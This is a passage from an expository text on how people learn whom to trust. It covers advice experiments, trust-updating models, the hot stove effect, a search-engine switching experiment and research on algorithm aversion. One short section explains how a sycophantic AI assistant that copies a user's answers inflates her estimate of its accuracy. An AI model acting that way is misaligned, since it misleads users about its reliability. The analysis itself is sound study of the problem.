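In the dot-counting experiment described earlier, volunteers came to value accurate advisers without any feedback, but the advisers' mistakes were independent of the volunteers' own. Pescetelli and Yeung removed this independence in their next experiment. They gave 46 new volunteers four virtual advisers, one for each combination of accuracy (about 80% or 60%) and agreement with the volunteer (about 80% or 60%). The volunteers were right on about 70% of trials.

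One of the advisers was accurate but often disagreed with the volunteer, and another was inaccurate but usually agreed. When the volunteer was right, both agreed equally often, on 5.5 trials in seven. When the volunteer was wrong, the accurate adviser agreed only one time in six, and the inaccurate one agreed five times in six. The inaccurate adviser was therefore slightly more likely to agree with a mistake than with a correct answer, so its agreement should have made volunteers less confident.

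Volunteers who heard a tone after each wrong answer gave higher trust ratings to accurate advisers, and somewhat higher ratings to advisers who tended to agree with them. Among volunteers without this feedback, trust ratings rose with agreement, and accuracy had no detectable effect. Accurate advice still changed these volunteers' answers somewhat more than inaccurate advice did, but this effect was only borderline significant and smaller than the effect of agreement.

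Pescetelli and Yeung think confidence explains this remaining sensitivity. A person who treats agreement as accuracy can never discover that an adviser is better than she is, because even a perfect adviser will agree with her only as often as she is right. She can do better by giving more weight to agreement on the questions she feels sure of, as long as she is more likely to be right on those questions. In a third experiment, with 48 volunteers in the analysis, all the advisers had the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement. One agreed more often with correct answers the volunteer was sure of, and another with correct answers the volunteer was unsure of. With feedback, volunteers trusted the adviser who supported them when they were unsure, whose advice was more useful. Without it, they gave their highest ratings to the adviser who agreed with their confident answers. Those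 ratings were clearly higher than a neutral adviser's, but the difference from the more useful adviser's could have been chance.

Groups can divide for the same reason. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a network of agents who repeatedly guessed which of two events had occurred, heard another agent's opinion and revised their trust in that agent. Half the agents expected one event and half expected the other, but the two halves were equally accurate on average. Agents trusted both halves equally when they got regular feedback, but came to put more trust in agents who shared their expectations when feedback was rare and the evidence weak.

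### When other sources supply the yardstick

People often have no view of their own to compare with a source's, and can only compare sources with one another. Chuang, Zhu and Rogers (2024), in *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning*, asked students to imagine being stranded on an island with three other survivors. In each of 100 rounds, a fruit was hidden in a box, each survivor said whether to eat it fresh or make jam, and the student decided. The fruits varied along a single scale with a cut-off in the middle, and each survivor used a slightly different cut-off. By design, the survivors would be right about 95%, 86% and 67% of the time. The 86% survivor's cut-off lay between the other two, so at least one of the others always agreed with him.

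The students who never learned the right answer rated this middle survivor as the most accurate, knowledgeable and trustworthy. Those who learned it on even a quarter of the trials gave the highest ratings to the survivor who really was the most accurate. This modest amount of feedback was enough to overcome the influence of the majority, at least in a simple task where each survivor followed a fixed rule.

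The experiment tests a theory of how people fill in missing feedback. In the standard hedge algorithm, a learner lowers her trust in a source each time it proves wrong, and leaves her trust unchanged when the answer stays hidden. Chuang and colleagues add a "delusional" step for when the answer is hidden. The learner penalises each source in proportion to her total trust in the sources that contradict it, as though she had drawn the missing answer from her current beliefs. This version matched the students' choices better than the standard algorithm did.

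A second experiment, completed by 77 students, separated the two theories more sharply. On the first five trials, students saw that one survivor was always right and the other two were always wrong. Students got no feedback on the remaining 95 trials. When one of the discredited survivors always agreed with the trusted one on those trials, students rated him above the other. When the two discredited survivors agreed with each other instead, students rated the two about equally.

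The delusional step gives an established source an advantage unrelated to its accuracy. Suppose a listener places 80% of her trust in an incumbent and 20% in a newcomer. Each time the two sources disagree and the truth stays hidden, she penalises the newcomer four times as heavily as the incumbent. The gap widens even if the newcomer was right every time. A more accurate newcomer has to disagree with the incumbent sometimes, and without feedback it loses trust each time it is right and the incumbent is wrong. Chuang and colleagues didn't test this case, and their first experiment suggests that occasional feedback could reverse the effect.

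### When belief and trust change together

A listener can also use her current belief to judge a source while using the source's reports to revise that belief. If a stranger tells her that the Earth is flat, she may find that claim very slightly more likely, but she mostly concludes that the stranger is unreliable. The philosopher Erik Olsson turned this idea into a Bayesian model, and von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) examined the model in simulations in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*.

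Suppose a listener is 90% sure of a claim and gives a source's report a two-thirds chance of being right. The source then contradicts the claim. With the starting distribution of trust that von Sydow and colleagues use, her belief falls to 82% and her trust in the source to 55%. This update is sensible if her 90% came from good evidence. But if it came from a few misleading early reports, she has lowered her trust in the source for being right, and will give its next correction less weight. The order of the evidence therefore affects her final belief, which would not happen if her trust stayed fixed.

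In earlier simulations by the same group, isolated agents who revised their trust in this way did about as well as agents who never revised it, and sometimes slightly worse. The 2019 study put 50 agents in a network where they could share their opinions about a claim that was always true. Agents who both communicated and revised their trust moved towards the truth fastest at first. When the evidence pointed the right way only 66% of the time, agents who communicated but kept their trust fixed later overtook them, because some networks of trust-revising agents split into groups with opposite beliefs and stayed split. An agent who thinks a source is wrong more often than right treats its reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion, so hearing from the other side made each group more certain. Such a split can occur without loyalties or a wish to be proved right, since the agents had neither.

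### When AI models agree

A user who judges an AI assistant by whether it agrees with her faces an additional problem if it is sycophantic. In the two-answer example, suppose an assistant that is right 70% of the time, independently of the user, starts copying her answer on one question in ten. Its accuracy falls slightly, to 69%, but its agreement with her rises from 54% to 58.6%, so she would infer that it is right 93% of the time.

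If she asks a second assistant without revealing her own opinion, she keeps that opinion out of the comparison, but assistants often give the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found this was more common between models from the same company or with the same architecture. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because one was built from the other.

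In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of models on legal questions, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose two assistants each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would both be right on 64 questions and both wrong on four, giving the same wrong answer on about one of those four. An answer they agreed on would then be right 98% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12 questions and choose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases. They are both right on 72 questions and share a wrong answer on about ten, so an answer they agree on is right only 87% of the time. That is still better than the 80% accuracy of either assistant alone, but a user who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the reliability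 of their agreement.

How often models fail together therefore matters as much as whether they choose the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou combine the two in one measure. They had each model answer every question five times and calculated how often a pair gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one of them was wrong. This share is closer to what a user needs to know than agreement among errors alone, because it also includes cases where one model was right and could have exposed the other's mistake.

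Adding more models may not solve the problem. On the Colombian questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the pattern of votes was not a reliable way to tell which one. On at least six questions in every hundred, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. A user who never saw the correct answers and judged each model by how often it agreed with the others would have counted those questions against the best model.

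## How choosing whom to consult limits what is learned

A listener can misjudge a source even if she always finds out whether the reports she receives were right, because she normally finds this out only for the sources she consults. A mistaken low opinion can last indefinitely because it keeps her from consulting the source and getting the evidence that would correct her.

### The hot stove effect

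Experience corrects overestimates much more reliably than underestimates. Someone who drops an option after bad results gets no further results from it, so if she was merely unlucky, she never finds out. If good luck makes her overrate an option, she keeps using it, and its later results lower her opinion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They use it to explain why people and organisations often seem to avoid risk and resist change. This behaviour is usually attributed to a dislike of risk, but learning from experience can also produce it.

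The following illustration uses invented numbers. A user tries a new source that is right 80% of the time. Her prior has the weight of four right answers and one wrong one, which statisticians write as Beta(4,1), so her initial estimate of its accuracy is 4/5, exactly the true value. She knows from long experience that her usual source is right 70% of the time. She finds out whether each answer she receives was right, and she always consults the source she rates higher. If the new source gets its first question wrong, her estimate becomes

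4 / (5 + 1) = 0.67

This estimate is below 0.70, so she goes back to her usual source and never learns that the new one is better. This happens to one user in five. If the first answer is right, her estimate rises to 0.83, and one error then lowers it only to 0.71, but a few errors close together can still make her leave. About 36% of users leave within ten answers, and more than 40% leave eventually. All of them started with accurate trust and updated it correctly. Users who reacted to errors more sharply than Bayes' rule allows would leave even more often.

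Now suppose the new source is right only 60% of the time and users start with the same prior. They trust it far too much at first, but they keep consulting it for as long as they overrate it. With enough answers, their estimates are certain to fall below 0.70, and every user returns to the better source.

The trap depends on the user getting no information about a source she has dropped. If she still sees its answers, as she might with a forecast on a screen at the station, her estimate of its accuracy will recover. The trap also requires a tolerable alternative, since a user without one would keep consulting the source and learn its true accuracy.

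*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) reports that experiments on individuals give the hot stove effect good support, and that finance researchers have used it to explain how much risk executives take. Psychologists have also used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since people usually find out whether a stranger is honest only if they trust the stranger.

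### When a low opinion only reduces use

After a bad experience with a source, people often use it less rather than abandon it. Denrell gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when it can't fill its places. He shows that the bias is weaker in such cases but remains.

In his simplest example, a learner observes two results from an option whose results have a long-run average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If they average above zero, she observes ten more results, and if they average below zero, only one more. She then averages everything she has seen. The expected value of this final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one. If the number of observations were fixed, the average would be as likely to be too high as too low.

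This happens because she dilutes good luck more than bad luck. If her first two results average +1, ten more results with an expected value of zero bring the expected average down to 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, one more such result brings the expected average up only to −2/3, or −0.67. Denrell proves that the bias arises for any distribution of results, as long as better early results lead the learner to take a larger sample.

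The bias shrinks as the learner gathers more results. A person who keeps consulting a source, even occasionally, will therefore judge it correctly in the end, though it may take a long time. If she gives a newcomer one question in a hundred, she needs 10,000 questions to see a hundred of its answers. If she underestimates the newcomer and stops consulting it entirely, she can't correct her mistake.

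A Bayesian learner stays closer to her prior when she has little evidence, which keeps her from treating an average of three results as seriously as an average of twelve. Denrell finds that Bayesian learners' estimates are correct on average, but that most of these learners still end up pessimistic. He simulated learners facing options whose true averages were centred on zero, so that half were positive and half negative. Under the same sampling rule, 53.4% of learners ended with a negative estimate, or 57.7% when the results were noisier. The optimistic minority had seen more results and therefore held more extreme estimates, which balanced the average.

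A source's share of users depends on how many people prefer it, regardless of how strongly. If every learner in the simulation had to choose between her option and an alternative known to be worth zero, 53% to 58% would choose the alternative, although only half of the options were worth less than zero. This version of the effect therefore gives the established alternative an advantage but would rarely decide the outcome alone.

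### Why a patient user may still give up too soon

The user who left after one error was thinking only about her next answer. A more patient user would see that another try takes little effort and might reveal a source worth using for years. Mathematicians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to decide how long to keep trying machines that currently look worse before settling on one.

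If future winnings count for less than present ones, and each machine's results reveal nothing about the others, the gambler's best strategy is to play the machine with the highest Gittins index. This score reflects both the machine's expected payoff and the value of what she might learn by playing it.

In the earlier illustration, suppose the user gives each question 90% of the weight of the one before. She no longer leaves after one wrong first answer. She rates the new source at 0.67, but the chance that it will prove better than 0.70 justifies another try. If the second answer is also wrong, her estimate falls to 4/7, or 0.57, another try is no longer worthwhile, and she leaves for good. At least one user in 25 will do the same, although the new source is better than the one they return to.

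Economists have known since the 1970s that even the best strategy can lead to incomplete learning. In 1974, Michael Rothschild considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can choose from a finite list of prices. Even a seller who experiments optimally may settle permanently on the wrong price. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, study a more general problem in which a decision-maker can sacrifice present rewards for information. Her beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth, and whether it is optimal for her to learn everything depends on the problem. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, show that discounting future rewards leads to incomplete learning in a general version of the bandit problem.

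Trying a source has immediate drawbacks and later benefits. Once a user's estimate of the source is low enough, the expected benefits no longer justify a trial, and without trials the estimate can't recover. A more patient user will try more often and is less likely to settle on the worse source, but some risk remains as long as she discounts the future at all. Each person may therefore be right to stop, given what she has seen, while a population of such people underuses a better source.

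The risk is smaller if using one source also provides evidence about another. Two AI assistants built on the same model may have similar strengths and weaknesses, so someone who switches from one to the other still learns something about both.

### When other people keep a source in view

Sometimes a person can't avoid a source she has a low opinion of. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell used this to explain why people may favour members of their own group. People keep meeting members of their group whatever their first impression, so mistaken bad impressions get corrected. Mistaken bad impressions of outsiders last longer because people can avoid outsiders.

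Popularity can have a similar effect. In *Interdependent Sampling and Social Influence*, Denrell and Le Mens (2007) consider people whose friends affect only what they try. These people have no wish to agree with their friends and don't treat their friends' opinions as evidence. Their attitudes still become correlated, because someone who dislikes an activity that her friends enjoy will keep encountering it and may find that she was wrong.

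The same would apply to a user who gave up on a popular source after an unlucky start. If her colleagues kept forwarding its answers and she could see whether they were right, her estimate would climb back towards 0.8. If she also gave up on an equally accurate source that nobody around her used, her estimate of it would stay low because she would see no more of its answers. She would end up trusting the popular source more, even though both were equally accurate and she had judged all the evidence fairly.

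### Preferring a familiar source to a more expert one

A listener may stop consulting a source because she underestimates it. She may also choose a familiar source over a stranger she knows is more expert, because she knows how to interpret the familiar one. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, give the example of election polls. A poll with a well-known lean can be more useful than a larger poll with an unknown lean, because readers can correct for the lean they know.

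In their model, people face a new question in each period, and the answer is a number. Each person has her own prior about such questions, which Sethi and Yildiz call her perspective, and receives some private evidence. Her opinion is a weighted average of the two:

opinion = (μ + πx) / (1 + π)

Here μ is her perspective, x is her evidence and π is her expertise, meaning the precision of that evidence. Precision is one divided by the variance, so her evidence has a variance of 1/π around the truth. Everyone can see each person's expertise on the current question, but not anyone else's perspective or evidence.

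A listener who hears this opinion wants to recover x. Multiplying the opinion by (1 + π)/π gives x + μ/π. She can subtract her best guess of μ, but she remains uncertain about it. If v is the precision of her knowledge of the source's perspective, the total noise in what she learns is

1/π + 1/(π²v)

The first term comes from the source's imperfect evidence and the second from the listener's imperfect understanding of the source. The listener consults the source with the lowest sum of the two.

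Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a familiar source has an expertise of 1 and the listener knows its perspective with a precision of 10. Its noise is 1 + 0.1, or 1.10. A stranger has an expertise of 1.5, but the listener knows the stranger's perspective with a precision of only 1. The stranger's noise is 0.67 + 0.44, or 1.11, so the listener narrowly prefers the familiar source. If she knew both perspectives perfectly, the noise would be 1 for the familiar source and 0.67 for the stranger, and she would clearly prefer the stranger.

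Each consultation also teaches her something about the source's perspective. If her own expertise is λ, consulting a source raises v by

(1 + λ) / [π(1 + λ + π)]

and leaves v unchanged for every source she didn't consult. She learns more about a perspective when she is well informed herself, because she can better guess what evidence the source had and attribute the rest of the opinion to its perspective. She learns less when the source is very expert, since its opinion then mostly reflects its evidence.

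Suppose the listener's own expertise is 1. One consultation with the stranger would raise v from 1 to 1.38 and reduce the stranger's noise to 0.99, making the stranger the better choice on the next similar question. But the listener considers only the current question, where the familiar source is better by 0.01. She consults that source and learns still more about its perspective, which increases its advantage over the stranger.

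Expertise varies from question to question, so a stranger may still get a chance when she knows much more than the familiar source. Whether such chances continue depends on the lowest and highest expertise that anyone can have, a and b, and on the precision v₀ with which people know each other's perspectives at the start. Sethi and Yildiz prove that history has no lasting effect if

v₀ > a / [b(b − a)]

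The threshold comes from comparing two sources. One has the lowest expertise and a perfectly known perspective, so its noise is 1/a. The other has the highest expertise, but its perspective is known only with precision v₀. If the second source is still less noisy, familiarity alone can never rule anyone out. Listeners then keep consulting everyone from time to time, come to understand them all, and in the long run nearly always choose the best-informed person on each question.

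In the illustration, suppose expertise always lies between 1 and 1.5. The threshold is then 1.33, and the stranger's precision of 1 is below it. The listener prefers the familiar source even though the stranger is at her most expert and the familiar source is at its least, so the listener will never consult the stranger again. If the listener initially knew both perspectives with a precision of 1, somewhere between 12 and 22 consultations with one source would have been enough to exclude the other permanently.

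Opinion leaders can emerge when v₀ is below the threshold, and they are certain to emerge when it is low enough. If expertise ranges from 1 to 2, the threshold is 0.5 and leadership becomes certain below about 0.07. Everyone else consults the person who happens to know most about the first question, and that person consults the second-best informed. One consultation is enough to make these choices permanent, so people keep consulting the leader even on questions about which others know more.

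Between these two levels, the outcome depends on chance. People who consult the same source can learn different amounts about it because their own expertise differs, and this may later lead them to choose different sources. The population can divide into groups that listen only to their own members. Each person usually ends up with only a few sources. When Sethi and Yildiz simulated groups of 15 with v₀ at 0.3 and expertise of either 1 or 2, about 90% of individuals settled on three to five sources.

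Learning the right answer afterwards doesn't necessarily lead listeners to consult a wider range of experts. In one version of the model, the listeners and the experts are separate groups, and everyone sees the right answer after each question. All the listeners still settle on the same set of experts, which is a tiny fraction of the total when there are many to choose from. This is because the right answer helps listeners interpret only the experts they have already heard.

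Listeners who care about the future will sometimes consult a stranger to learn her perspective, but Sethi and Yildiz find that these listeners still settle on a small set of sources if v₀ is below the threshold. If people revise their own perspectives as the answers to past questions become public, all perspectives converge in the long run and people consult whoever is best informed. However, people with firm views converge slowly, and the possibility of revision makes familiarity matter more in the early periods.

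The model is theoretical, and it assumes that everyone can see how expert each source is, which removes the main difficulty in learning whom to trust. But this makes the result more worrying, because people can become attached to a less expert source without any mistaken belief about it. Better information about sources' accuracy would not end the listener's attachment in the example, since she already knows that the stranger has better evidence.

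Sethi and Yildiz also apply the model to people who need outside advice on a series of cases, such as journal editors choosing referees. Each case and each expert belongs to one of two fields. Editors become more attached to experts in their own field because they learn those experts' perspectives faster. Experts in the larger field also receive a disproportionate share of cases outside it, because editors have come to know them by consulting them often on common cases. By the same logic, someone who uses an AI assistant every day for programming might ask it a legal question before trying a better legal source, because she is used to interpreting its answers.

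### Paying people to try another search engine

Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide. People may use it because its results are better, because they have mistaken beliefs about its rivals, or because it is the default in many browsers. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with a field experiment in which they paid people to use Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

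In March and April 2024 they recruited desktop users in the United States, 2,354 of whom installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The main analysis covers the 1,461 eligible participants who kept it for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

- A control group received no help or payment to change search engines.
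- An active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and received instructions for setting it.
- A switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for at least 90% of their searches over two weeks. They then made the same active choice, without payment.
- A default change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change it back.

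Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect. Only 1.2% of Google users in the active choice group picked Bing. If people had stayed with Google only because changing the setting was a nuisance, many more would have switched. But most had little experience of Bing, so their choice doesn't show that they were well informed.

Trying Bing had a much larger effect. In the $10 bonus group, 58% of Google users switched for the payment, and 33% of those who switched chose to stay with Bing when it ended. Allcott and colleagues found that in the last week of the experiment, Bing's share of searches was 22% in the bonus group, across all payment levels and including people who had refused the offer, compared with 2.5% in the active choice group. Both groups had faced the same choice, but many people in the bonus group had first used Bing for two weeks.

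Participants also compared the two search engines on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Among Google users who accepted the $10 offer, the average overall rating was −1.43 before they tried Bing and rose by 0.53 afterwards. In a final survey of former Google users who had stayed with Bing after the bonus, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (participants could give both reasons). Only the first reason shows that they had underestimated Bing, because people can also get used to a source that is no better than they expected.

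Another part of the experiment suggests that Google users had expected Bing's normal results to be almost as bad as the same results in reverse order. For half of the Google users in the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, putting the least relevant links first. After two weeks, these participants rated the relevance of Bing's links about as low as they had before trying Bing, or slightly lower.

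People who started with Bing showed no such change. After being paid to use Google, they were about as likely to choose it as Bing users who had only been asked to choose. Allcott and colleagues infer that Bing users already had a good idea of Google's quality. This is plausible because Google is so widely used, but the comparison included only 65 people.

These results fit the idea that people underestimate sources they don't use, but they don't establish that Google is entrenched in the sense of being less accurate than an available rival. Most participants still preferred Google after trying Bing, and the experiment measured what people liked and chose, not how often each search engine led them to the truth. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share of the US desktop market from 11% to 24%, leaving Google dominant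 but with a smaller lead. The participants were younger and more educated than US adults overall, and as members of a paid survey panel they may have been unusually willing to change their habits for money.

### How a default changes what people learn

A default is the source a person consults unless she chooses another, so she keeps getting answers from it even when it doesn't look better than its rivals. If an unlucky early error makes her underrate the default, she may go on using it out of habit, and further answers will correct her opinion. She would stop consulting a rival after the same error, and so wouldn't get the answers that could correct her opinion of it.

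The default change group shows how long this can last. Of the Google users in it, 81% accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two days. Among those who switched, Bing's share of searches was still 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When Allcott and colleagues asked people in this group why they were still using Bing, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. The default gave some people enough experience to change their minds, while others were not paying attention.

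Using a model fitted to the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that asking people to choose a search engine when they first install Chrome would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points, because people would choose before trying Bing. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points, but it would leave many people using a search engine they liked less, at an estimated cost of $73 per person per year. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would reduce Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off on average. The researchers only simulated these policies, so the figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that everyone learns Bing's true quality within two weeks.

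### When the trap works against a dominant source

The hot stove effect harms whichever source people can easily stop consulting, which can be the dominant one. If 80% of a population started out using the accurate new source in the first illustration, many would still leave it for a worse rival after a few early errors, and they would have no reason to come back.

People with long experience of a source are much less likely to leave it after a few errors. In the illustration, one error on the first answer was enough to make a new user leave. If she had instead seen 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, her estimate would again be 0.8, but it would take 16 errors in a row to bring it below 0.70. A dominant source is therefore most at risk of losing new users, and existing users who try it on an unfamiliar kind of question and judge it separately there.

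A dominant source can't rely on being overrated if people find out when it is wrong. It is safe only if they expect its rivals to be even less accurate. In the earlier example, nobody consulted the more accurate newcomer because people initially expected it to be right only half the time. If they had expected it to be right 80% of the time, they would have tried it, and many would have stayed with it.

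The same reasoning applies to AI assistants as a class. The non-users who told Pew Research Center that they distrust chatbots' accuracy may be right about the questions they have in mind, but if they are wrong, they won't learn it from their own use. The problem is worse when a source's accuracy changes. Someone who tried an assistant once, got a wrong answer and gave up may have judged it correctly at the time, but her estimate won't change even if later versions improve.

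## How trust changes after a visible error

Whether a listener stays with a source depends largely on how she reacts to its mistakes. Most experiments on this compare human advisers with algorithms, meaning any formula or program that makes predictions. In some experiments, people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In others, people show algorithm appreciation, giving advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. For the most part, appreciation describes people who have not yet seen the algorithm make an error, and aversion describes people who have.

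### A rule for gaining and losing trust

Suppose a listener's trust rises by a share g of its remaining distance to 1 each time a source proves right, and falls by a share l of its current level each time the source proves wrong. If the source is right with probability p, her trust T changes on average by

pg(1 − T) − (1 − p)lT

per answer. Gains and losses balance at

T = pg / [pg + (1 − p)l]

Her trust keeps moving with each answer, but it settles around this level.

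If g and l are equal, the formula reduces to T = p, so her trust is correct on average. A single error can still change her trust much more than a single success. With both shares at 0.1 and trust at 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 and an error removes 0.09. Bayesian updating also reacts more to the error, because an error is more surprising than a success when she thinks the source is accurate. A strong reaction to an error therefore doesn't prove bias. Under this rule, her updating is biased against the source only if l is larger than g.

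Suppose g is 0.1 and l is 0.3. If a source is right 90% of the time and the listener notices every error, her trust settles at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.03), or 0.75. A second source is right only 70% of the time, but she notices just a tenth of its errors and counts the rest as successes. It therefore seems to be right 97% of the time, and her trust in it settles at 0.92.

She ranks the worse source higher because she sees fewer of its errors. Her harsh reaction to errors widens the gap but doesn't cause it. With g and l both at 0.1, she would still trust the better source less, at 0.90 against 0.97. As long as she applies the same g and l to both, she ends up trusting the source that seems to be right more often. The 70% source gets more trust whenever she notices fewer than a third of its errors, because she then sees it fail less than 10% of the time.

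Her ranking can also be wrong when every error is visible, if she forgives some sources more easily than others. Suppose she keeps l at 0.3 for a machine that is right 90% of the time but uses 0.1 for a person who is right 80% of the time. She will trust the person more than the machine, at 0.80 compared with 0.75.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people do treat machines more harshly. They ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had performed relative to their classmates. A statistical model did the same from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions with the correct answers, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the answers, some did both,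 and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model did better than people in all five studies. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Among those who had seen both human and model results, 83% had seen the model do better, and even they were usually less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

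Confidence ratings followed the same pattern. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in themselves was 2.70 without seeing their own results and 2.47 after seeing them, a difference that could have been due to chance.

People's reliance on the model fell further than their trust in it. After seeing the model perform, they were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most bet on the human. In the largest study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen its results and 55% if they had, a clear but modest difference.

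Seeing errors also made some of the participants' beliefs more accurate. In the same study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. People who had seen both the model's results and their own expected about 16 from the model and nine from themselves. These estimates were still too high, but they were closer to the truth. Seeing the results led people to make worse choices even though they still expected the model to do better than they would.

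One reason may be that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. A person's past error would then be a weaker guide to their next prediction. But participants in the first study were off by about 27 percentile points on average in both the practice round and the bonus round, so they showed no sign of improvement. The aversion also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own judgment doesn't fully explain it.

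### Favouring the algorithm before any error

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people who had not seen an algorithm make a mistake preferred its advice to advice from other people. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the correct answer, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved, on average, 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, compared with 30% for the others.

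The same thing happened when people predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to guess the result for attraction, the researchers on average predicted that people would prefer human advice.

Another of their experiments used the airline task from the aversion studies, but participants chose before seeing any results. 88% preferred to base their bonus on the algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. Dietvorst's participants had also either favoured the model or been indifferent before they saw its results. The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. Many people start with a favourable view of an algorithm and lose confidence when they see it fail.

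People can appreciate algorithms and still give their advice too little weight. Some participants who read that an algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates moved only 34% of the way towards it, although they should have adopted it almost entirely. Experts can be even more reluctant. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

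Both patterns can arise without any special feeling about machines. In Biswas's simulation, they emerge because a checked answer changes a user's belief more than an unchecked one. Users who check an answer and find an error lose trust sharply, while those who don't check keep their favourable impression.

### Whether trust recovers

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, compared how people use forecasting advice from humans and from automated systems. People showed no general preference for human advice, but after receiving bad advice, they reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. In his dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) found that people judged an automated adviser even more harshly if it had replaced a human.

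More recent experiments have cast doubt on how general this reaction is. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had 87 people forecast river levels over ten rounds and decide how high to stack sandbags. Participants saw the same numerical advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The advice in the first round was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

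The bad forecast didn't reduce people's use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight people gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). The sample was small, and this difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only after Leffrang and colleagues adjusted for people's initial expectations. The screen showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have helped participants see the bad forecast as an exception.

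Schultze's *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports a preregistered experiment designed to give algorithm aversion the best chance of appearing, but participants favoured the algorithm. Schultze adds that evidence of aversion is scarce in experiments where people can move partway towards the advice. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster for the whole bonus round, so a small loss of confidence could reverse their decision.

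Recovery after an error matters as much as the initial drop. In the formula for settled trust, the loss after each error (l) and the gain after each success (g) matter only through their ratio, so doubling g has the same effect as halving l. With l at 0.3, raising g from 0.1 to 0.2 increases settled trust in the 90% source from 0.75 to 0.86. An experiment that stops right after the error can't detect the effect of recovery.

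In the original illustration, one error cuts the listener's trust from 0.75 to 0.525, and it takes about six right answers in a row to bring it back to 0.75. If she has already left for another source, she won't see those answers.

### What recent reviews found

*Algorithm Aversion* and *Algorithm appreciation* appeared before chatbots were widely used, and attitudes have changed since. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Only 67 of the 440 results measured behaviour.

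MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a second review, in which Jackson Lu and his colleagues analysed 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and the decision didn't call for personal treatment. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud but not for therapy, job interviews or medical diagnosis. Robots drew the most negative responses in the first review but more favourable ones than other algorithms in the second.

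These reviews mainly describe how people feel about AI compared with humans. Those attitudes affect initial trust in a source, but they don't show how far trust falls after an error. Language models can have such attitudes too. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), eight models rated their trust in algorithms and in human experts for various tasks. All eight rated human experts higher, by averages of 5 to 31 points, depending on the model. The models included Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are now several generations old.

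### What makes an error more damaging

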